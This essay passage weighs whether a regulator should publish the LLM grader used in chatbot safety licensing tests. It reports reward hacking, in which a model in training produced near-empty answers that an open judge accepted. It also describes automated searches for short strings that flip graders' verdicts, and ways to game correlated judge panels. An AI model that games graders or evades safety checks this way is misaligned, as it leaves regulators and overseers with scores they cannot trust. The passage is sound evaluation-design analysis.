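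In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair criticism of the claim about Chatbot Arena, but the use of an LLM judge makes the experiment more relevant to other tests that use one, since the score more than doubled without any training against the judge.

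A regulator may want developers to train for a safety test to some extent. If developers read the public rubric and train their chatbots to give safe answers to similar questions, the rubric has served its purpose. But a chatbot might learn to be safe only on questions that look like test questions. Giving every model the same preparation before scoring it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help much, because the regulator has to judge the chatbot that customers will use.

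### Credit ratings for bundled loans

Credit ratings are a closer precedent for handing out the grader itself. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky loans and sold investors slices of the bundle. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so they would lose money only if a large share of the loans failed. Rating agencies used statistical models to decide how much of each bundle deserved their best grade, AAA, and gave the banks the software.

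In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz examined bundles of corporate loans with an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. By value, most of the slices of these bundles were still rated AAA. The bundles also had very similar structures. Benmelech and Dlugosz link this similarity to issuers designing the bundles around the rating agencies' models.

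Suppose a rating agency's software rates a slice of a loan pool AAA if it loses money in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulations. An issuer that can run the software will enlarge the AAA slice until it barely passes. If the model underestimates how often loans fail together, every issuer's AAA slice will be too large by as much as the error allows, and investors will bear the extra risk.

Critics expect developers to do this with a published grader. But a high grade for part of a risky bundle can be legitimate, because the people who own the lower slices absorb the first losses. The top slices of corporate-loan bundles mostly came through the crisis well, while many bundles built from mortgage securities collapsed. Designing bundles to suit the model did the most harm where the model was most wrong. The agencies also earned their fees from the issuers they rated, which gave them a reason to be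 lenient whether or not anyone had the software. A government regulator wouldn't have that particular conflict.

### The missing case

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a developer training a released model against the published grader of an official test. The Qwen team came close when it trained a model against its own Qwen3Guard, but this was an experiment that it reported openly. One team at TREC built a search system around a published grading prompt to exploit automatic grading, but it was taking part in a research evaluation and had no product to sell. Llama 4 is the closest example in terms of motive, but human voters did the grading in the Arena.

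This gap is weak evidence that developers behave well. Few official tests have used a single published grader, and none has decided whether a major company could sell its chatbot, so there have been few chances to catch anyone. Companies also rarely say which graders they train against. A developer could have good reasons to use a public safety classifier as a reward, without knowing that a regulator would later adopt the same one, and outsiders would see only a high score. A regulator could at least require applicants to declare which graders they used in training. A company that had tuned its chatbot to the official grader would then have to disclose this or make a false declaration.

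## Whether publication makes graders harder to fool

People who favour publication respond to the evidence on gaming by arguing that if a grader's weights are public, outsiders will find its faults and somebody will fix them, as happens with open-source software. Researchers have found many faults in public graders and repaired some of them. How much this helps an official test depends on whether the repairs work against new tricks and whether the test can switch to a repaired grader.

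### Near-empty answers that passed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented faults, which the researchers found by accident while training a model with the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given each question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and only had to decide whether the two answers matched. Partway through training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only phrases that would normally introduce a solution, which the judge marked correct.

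The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions. Some answers were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were generic opening phrases. None contained a solution, so a sound grader would reject them all. The table shows how often each grader accepted them. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one answer on any one set of questions.

| Grader | Weights | Average accepted | Worst case |
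|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Public | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Public | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | Secret | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Public | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Public | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Secret | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | Secret | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Public | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | Public | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | Public | 0.1% | 2.9% |

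Some remedies were unreliable. Having the grader reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the grader's prompt worked very well on school mathematics, but a safety grader usually needs to know what the user asked.

The researchers built the two Master-RM models at the bottom of the table as a fix. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as incorrect. After checking that these additions included none of the ten test answers, they trained two Qwen models on all 180,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM still graded ordinary answers accurately, agreeing with people at a kappa of 0.90, the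 same as GPT-4o and almost the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement, though. Multi-sub RM was trained without them and still accepted just 1.1% of the near-empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the Qwen model it was built on. Adding the truncated answers mainly helped with the worst cases.

### Whether the repair held

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested Master-RM with a much larger set of tricks. Its program uses a model to predict likely next words where a solution should go, builds short strings from them, and keeps those that change a verdict from "no" to "yes". A model might plausibly write these strings, so a model in training could find them by chance. Searching one grader with one set of questions takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics chip.

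The researchers ran the search on six general-purpose models with four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings fooled the model on more than 90% of questions. This measure is harsh because it counts a question if any one string works, and there may be hundreds of strings.

Master-RM did far better, but at least one new string fooled it on about 2% of questions in two of the sets and on 9% to 10% in the other two. The original ten answers had fooled it on at most 0.02%. So the repair was incomplete, although some of the increase comes from having more strings to try. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of ordinary wrong answers instead of replacing the answers, Master-RM accepted none of those answers in a test with 200 questions. However, the strings came from searches on other models, and a search on Master-RM itself might find more that fool it.

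The researchers also retrained three other graders on 10,000 examples each, including many of the new strings labelled as wrong. For Omni-Judge, the first retraining didn't work against strings found on other model families, because one kind of trick dominated the training examples. Giving nine kinds of trick equal weight worked much better. The researchers then repeated their search with a different random seed and tried the strings the first search had missed.

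| Grader | Fooled before retraining | Fooled after retraining | Fooled by strings from the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (nine kinds weighted equally) | 30.4% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.5% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The last column is higher partly because the new search produced 3,954 strings, several times as many as the earlier test. Even so, the repair that looked nearly perfect against the earlier strings was clearly weaker against the new ones.

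A repair can also make a grader easier to fool. When the researchers trained Omni-Judge on 10 selected strings, unfamiliar strings fooled it on 4% of questions. When they trained it on 50, unfamiliar strings fooled it on 99.9%, far more than before the repair. They trained only one grader for each setting, so the exact numbers may be partly luck, but an evaluator would have to fully retest a repaired grader. The RobustJudge comparison covered both attacks and defences, and found no defence that was best on every measure.

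The most encouraging result comes from real training runs, in which the researchers used Qwen3-30B as the judge while training a small model on mathematics. They did ten runs with each version of the judge. Five runs with the original judge produced at least 200 wrongly rewarded answers out of 8,000, but none did with the repaired judge, and the average fell from 655 to 42. This suggests that repairs protect developers who aren't trying to cheat. It is weaker evidence about a developer that first runs its own search for ways to fool the judge.

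### Adversarial training

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turn finding and fixing faults into a routine that requires no new human grades. It has five steps:

1. Take the reward model that needs repair, $R_1$, and a second one, $R_2$, such as one trained on the same data in a different order.
2. Train a language model to write answers that $R_1$ scores highly and $R_2$ scores badly. Its reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, with $\lambda$ around 10, as long as $R_1$ rates the answer above the average for ordinary answers.
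3. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each one with a decent ordinary answer to the same question, and label the ordinary answer as better.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, retrain $R_1$ from scratch, and repeat.

After two rounds, the search no longer found answers that fooled the reward model. Training against the repaired model kept improving a chatbot for two to three times as many steps as training against an ordinary reward model. The chatbot's best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that its quality declined later. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

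A developer training against a published grader therefore needs a longer run before it over-optimizes, which is useful but doesn't stop a developer with a large budget. The routine also can't find tricks that fool both reward models. The search that failed after two rounds was the same kind that had supplied the training examples, so a different kind might still succeed.

None of this requires publication. Bukharin and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, used their search on two of Nvidia's own reward models. In about 80% of the cases that people checked, the answer the reward model preferred really was worse. An evaluator could run the same search on a secret grader for as long as its budget lasted. Publication would let more people search, in ways the evaluator might not have thought of.

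### Combining graders

An evaluator can also use several graders, so that a bad answer has to fool all of them. If two graders each miss 5% of violations and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. If the second grader also misses half of the violations the first one misses, which is roughly what happened with HarmBench's two graders, both will miss 2.5%.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the differences between graders matter. It compared single reward models with groups of five, using each to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the original model's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for a group whose members differed only in their final training, and 90% for a group whose members were trained separately from the beginning.

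Training a model against a group of graders still produced tricks that fooled every grader in it. In one experiment, a chatbot began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. In another, summaries doubled in length.

Researchers often express shared errors as an effective number of independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

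where $n$ is the number of graders and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven companies, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

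More accurate judges can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten small open judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, while three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding five small open judges to six leading closed ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one benchmark this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

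Panels of judges can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

All these correlations were measured on ordinary answers, but a developer that trains against a panel will look for the errors its members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on school mathematics against several evaluators at once, its accuracy rose at first and then fell while the panel's score kept rising, much as with a single evaluator. The risk is greater for a safety test, because public safety graders tend to fail on the same answers.

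### Who finds the faults first

A developer that trains a model against a public grader is searching for the grader's faults, even if unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues noticed the fault their training had exploited because the answers became absurdly short, but a subtler exploit would have looked like progress. A developer that notices a fault can report it, though one that needs a high score to get a licence benefits from keeping quiet.

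Academics and security researchers have better reasons to report faults, since they build careers on publishing them. They differ on how much to reveal. Zhao and colleagues printed all ten of their answers, which lets anyone test another grader but also shows cheats what to try. Li and colleagues plan to give their full collection of strings only to registered researchers with an academic affiliation. That restriction can do little to protect a grader with public weights, because a developer can repeat the search for such strings in under an hour.

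Whether reporting makes a grader safe also depends on how many faults are left. The repeated search allows a rough estimate, using the method by which ecologists count fish from the overlap between two catches. For a small Llama model, the two searches found 5,442 and 5,861 strings, with 2,175 in common. That suggests a total of about

$$\frac{5{,}442 \times 5{,}861}{2{,}175} \approx 14{,}700,$$

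so the first search had found just over a third. For a Qwen model, the same calculation gives about 1,150 strings, of which the first search had found about 60%. The true totals are probably higher, since some strings are easier to find than others. On the other hand, many strings exploit the same underlying weakness, and a good repair can block thousands of them at once.

Even so, the developer has the advantage, because the evaluator has to find and fix nearly every serious weakness, while the developer needs only one that works on a wide range of questions.

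### A repaired grader is a new grader

The comparison with open-source software fails because repairing a grader interferes with its purpose. When somebody reports a security hole in a web browser, its maintainers release a patch and the browser displays pages as before, so users have good reason to install it. A grader is meant to produce scores that people can compare, and a patch changes the scores. Programmers can also often fix a browser by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a grader can change its verdicts on answers unrelated to the fault.

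If an evaluator publishes its grader and keeps it fixed, every publicly reported fault makes the test easier to cheat. If it repairs the grader, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Jigsaw had the second problem with Perspective API, and Pozzobon and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different studies.

In the invented licensing test, suppose a chatbot gives 12,000 answers and the grader flags 10 of them (0.083%), so the chatbot stays under the 0.1% limit and passes. The regulator then repairs a fault in the grader, and the new version flags 14 of the same answers (0.117%). The chatbot now fails, although it hasn't changed. If the four extra answers really are violations, the new verdict is right, and the regulator needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens to the licence. In this case it could simply have people read the four answers.

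A workable system would have to treat each version as a separate grader:

- Every published score would name the version that produced it.
- As with rotation, the evaluator would regrade old answers with each new version. For 100 chatbots with 12,000 answers each, that is 1.2 million verdicts, or about $560 at the price quoted earlier for a closed Gemini judge.
- Before adopting a new version, the evaluator would test it on human-graded answers and on every trick reported so far, and check that the pass mark still made sense.
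- People who found a fault would report it privately, and the evaluator would publish the details only once the repaired version was in use.

An evaluator that has kept the answers can regrade them to make scores comparable across versions fairly easily. Replacing versions quickly enough is harder, because developers can start searching a new version for weaknesses the day it is published, and the long training run by Liu and colleagues described earlier took only five days. An evaluator that released one version a year would be using a grader with known weaknesses for most of that year, and one that released a version every month would have to pay for new human grades and checks each time.

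Rotating graders and publishing the retired ones avoids the worst of this. Outsiders can look for faults in the retired graders, and the evaluator can check whether the current grader shares them, though outsiders would find those faults later than if the current grader were public.

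## Whether a secret grader can be trusted

Under rotation, outsiders have to trust that the grader currently in use measures what the evaluator says it measures, that the evaluator used the same grader on every company's model, and that no developer had a copy early. People who favour secrecy think an evaluator can provide good evidence on these points without publishing the weights. It could try to do this in several ways, which prove quite different things.

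### Why a grader is easier to hide than a question

Test questions usually pass through the developer's computers, while the grader stays on the evaluator's. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the risk to the questions as part of a "mutual privacy problem", in which the evaluator and the developer each need information the other would rather keep private. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but the evaluator can't check whether they have retained its questions. It also has little power to insist on better terms, because outside testing was voluntary when the paper appeared and a developer could refuse.

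This problem mostly doesn't affect the grader, because a developer can take the test without having the grader and learns little about it from an overall grade. But a developer that fails will want to know why, and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, accepts that developers may need detailed findings to make their models safer. If the regulator in the licensing test returned its verdict on each of 12,000 answers, 14 tests would give a developer more labelled examples than the 164,000 that Liu and colleagues used to train copies of a judge, though their examples had finer scores than pass or fail. Returning only the flagged answers wouldn't help, because the developer would know the rest had passed.

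The regulator could protect its questions too by having developers send it their models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a voluntary programme in which developers submit models to a sealed-off environment for testing on data the models couldn't have been trained on. The developer then has to trust NIST with its weights, which may be worth tens of millions of dollars.

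Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to be able to hide their methods as well as their questions, and give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals to recognise the official test, and cut emissions only during the test. They suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have written this software without knowing the test procedure in detail. The example supports secret questions better than secret graders, since the cars recognised the driving routine rather than exploiting a flaw in the instrument that measured the exhaust.

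### Published error rates

The obvious way to show that a secret grader works is to publish how often it agrees with people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, says evaluators should validate automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and use the same graders and rubrics for every model they compare. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, but both rules make sense for safety tests too. It also helps to report how well people do at the same grading. RAND, the American research institute, found that in several cases a simple LLM grader was at least as accurate as human non-experts and cost over a thousand times less.

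For rare violations, a representative sample has to be enormous. Suppose the regulator thinks its grader catches 95% of violations and wants to measure this to within two percentage points. It needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

real violations. If 0.5% of answers violate the rubric, people would have to read about 91,000 answers to find that many. The regulator could get them much more cheaply by attacking chatbots until they misbehave, but then the sample would no longer represent ordinary answers. It would probably have to publish separate error rates for ordinary answers and for answers produced under attack, given how badly public graders did on the latter in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

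Outsiders also need to know who picked the sample and who labelled it. Evaluators rarely publish that much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Many of these benchmarks are public, so secrecy doesn't explain these findings, and publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

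To let outsiders check part of a private test, CAISI advises evaluators to share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. It advises those who can't share transcripts at all to publish their settings and explain how they looked for cheating. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose public repository holds records of past submissions. After people discovered that models could find fixes in a project's version history, they used those records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

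CAISI's advice is about tasks and transcripts, but a regulator could apply it to a secret grader by publishing 1,000 random answers from each test with the grader's verdicts. If the regulator tested 100 chatbots a year and 0.5% of answers contained violations, outsiders would get about 500 violations a year, enough to estimate for themselves what share the grader catches. Every developer would also get 100,000 labelled examples a year for training a copy of the grader. A smaller sample would make copying harder, but it would also make outsiders' estimates less precise.

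### Inspectors bound to secrecy

A regulator can instead let a few outsiders examine the grader under a confidentiality agreement. They could run it on answers they choose, try to reproduce some official scores, and check the records of who had access to the weights. This would give them some evidence of whether the grader is accurate, whether everyone was graded by the same one, and whether it leaked. ISED similarly recommends that AI tests in general be described at one level of detail for the public and another for trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers.

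ISED wants evaluators to disclose an LLM judge's prompt and model version. If the judge is a model that anyone can use, developers who know its name can tune their own models to score well with it. Disclosing these details only to inspectors avoids this, but the public then has to rely on the inspectors.

Recent arguments about who should inspect AI companies are useful here. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), then set out what would make such evaluations credible:

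- AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings.
- Companies should admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as security or privacy.
- Companies shouldn't be able to punish unflattering findings with lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
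- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

The letter concerns people who inspect developers, but most of it would also apply to people who inspect a regulator's grader. These inspectors would need to be independent of both the regulator and the developers, because the regulator has its own reasons to want a good report.

Conditions like these depend on the rules that enforce them. The Forum's letter cites its own standard, AEF-1, as an example. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic whose own disclosures report that an evaluator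 was discussing a job with the company, though the form correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them.

The gap is more serious for a secret grader than for an ordinary evaluation, because an inspector who joins a developer a month later still knows the grader's weaknesses, even if the inspector's report was honest. A regulator could forbid inspectors from taking such jobs until it retires the grader, which would be another reason to keep each grader's term short.

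Somebody also has to choose and pay the inspectors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims still depend on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. In the EU, a public authority can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August, has rules for these appointments and for protecting confidential information.

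### A fingerprint published in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. If the function is good, nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. The proposed LLM Olympiad would use hashes to commit to its tasks in advance, and a regulator could do the same with its grader.

Suppose that on January 1 the regulator computes the SHA-256 hash of its 16-gigabyte grader and publishes the result, a string of 64 characters. It tests 100 chatbots during the year, then retires the grader in December and releases the file and the chatbots' answers. Anyone can hash the file and compare the strings. If they match, the file is the grader the regulator had in January, and people can run it on the answers. If the regulator reported 10 flagged answers for one company and the released grader flags 40, the regulator either used a different grader for that company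 or misreported its verdicts.

The regulator has to get several details right:

- It should hash the grader prompt and settings along with the weights, since changing them can change the verdicts.
- It should add a long random number before hashing and reveal it at the end. Otherwise, if it had used a public model unchanged, a developer could hash every model it could download until one matched.
- It should publish only one hash for each term. If it published ten, it could wait and release whichever grader suited it.
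- It should also publish a hash of each chatbot's answers and verdicts at the time of the test, so that it can't alter them later.

Lushtaku and colleagues noted that reruns on different hardware can give slightly different results. If the limit is 0.1%, a chatbot with 12 flagged answers out of 12,000 passes and one with 13 fails, so the regulator needs a rule for results this close.

These checks would show that the regulator didn't swap the grader, but not that the grader was any good. A classifier that labelled every answer safe would also have a valid hash. They also wouldn't show whether anyone else had a copy, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. If an employee sent the grader to a developer in February, the hashes would still match in December.

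The scores might reveal that a developer had an early copy of the grader. In the earlier example, a developer that filtered its answers with the official grader had none flagged, although 0.5% were violations. If the next grader catches half of those, it will flag about 30 of the same 12,000 answers. A jump from 0 to 30 would look suspicious if other chatbots' counts barely changed, but it wouldn't prove a leak, since the developer might have practised on a very similar public grader.

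### Secure hardware

With a hash alone, outsiders can't check anything until the regulator releases the grader. Some processors can provide evidence immediately. They have a protected area, called an enclave, which runs a program that the machine's owner can't access and signs a statement identifying that program. The regulator could run its grader in an enclave and publish the signed statement with each score. Outsiders could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the grader with the published hash produced the score.

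An enclave might also solve the mutual privacy problem. The developer could put in its model and the evaluator its questions and grader, and neither would see the other's. Many of the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer. The main exception was a 2024 proof of concept by Trask and colleagues, which used enclaves to protect both sides. It could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. That version wouldn't have satisfied the many companies that keep their architecture secret too.

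Outsiders who rely on an enclave have to trust the company that makes the chip and holds the keys behind its signatures. Chips also have flaws. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's enclaves. Someone with such a key could forge a statement that an enclave had run a program when it hadn't.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could do much the same job without relying on a chip maker. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the grader's weights, which works like the hash. It then grades an answer and publishes the score with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce it. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

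Bucknall and colleagues describe two projects that applied such proofs to AI audits. Both hide the developer's model but assume the developer can see the whole audit, so they wouldn't keep test questions secret. That matters less for a grader, because the evaluator owns the hidden model and only has to prove something about its own calculation. The existing methods should therefore be easier to adapt.

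The proof is difficult to produce because it takes so much computing. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads, or about 8 trillion for a 500-token answer. The proof has to cover every operation, and proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it.

A regulator could reduce the work by committing to all its verdicts and then proving a random sample. Suppose the grader flagged 40 of a chatbot's 12,000 answers, and the regulator changed 28 of those verdicts so that the chatbot would pass with 12. A random sample of about 1,200 answers, a tenth of the total, would have a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict, which the regulator couldn't prove. Outsiders would still need some other assurance that the answers came from the chatbot on sale.

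### Moving the trust elsewhere

People who favour publication reply that all these methods still require outsiders to trust someone. For a validation report, they must trust the people who chose and labelled the sample. For confidential inspection they must trust the inspectors, and for an enclave, the chip maker. For a hash, they must trust the regulator to release the grader later, and an agency may never do so if it has lost its funding or discovered that its grader was embarrassingly bad.

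Moving the trust to the chip maker can still make cheating harder. If nobody could check the scores, a regulator could favour one company on its own. With an enclave, it would need the chip maker's help or a successful attack on the chip.

The reply is more convincing about whether the grader is any good. Cryptography can show which grader ran, but not where it goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge accepted near-empty answers, and they noticed only because they happened to be training a model against it. A small panel of inspectors could easily have missed the flaw.

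Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny compelling. They suggest accrediting evaluators, and allowing more secrecy for tests that involve national security than for less sensitive ones. A regulator could also let many more outsiders query the grader without giving them the weights. But the more people who could query it, the more likely one of them would be collecting labels for a developer.
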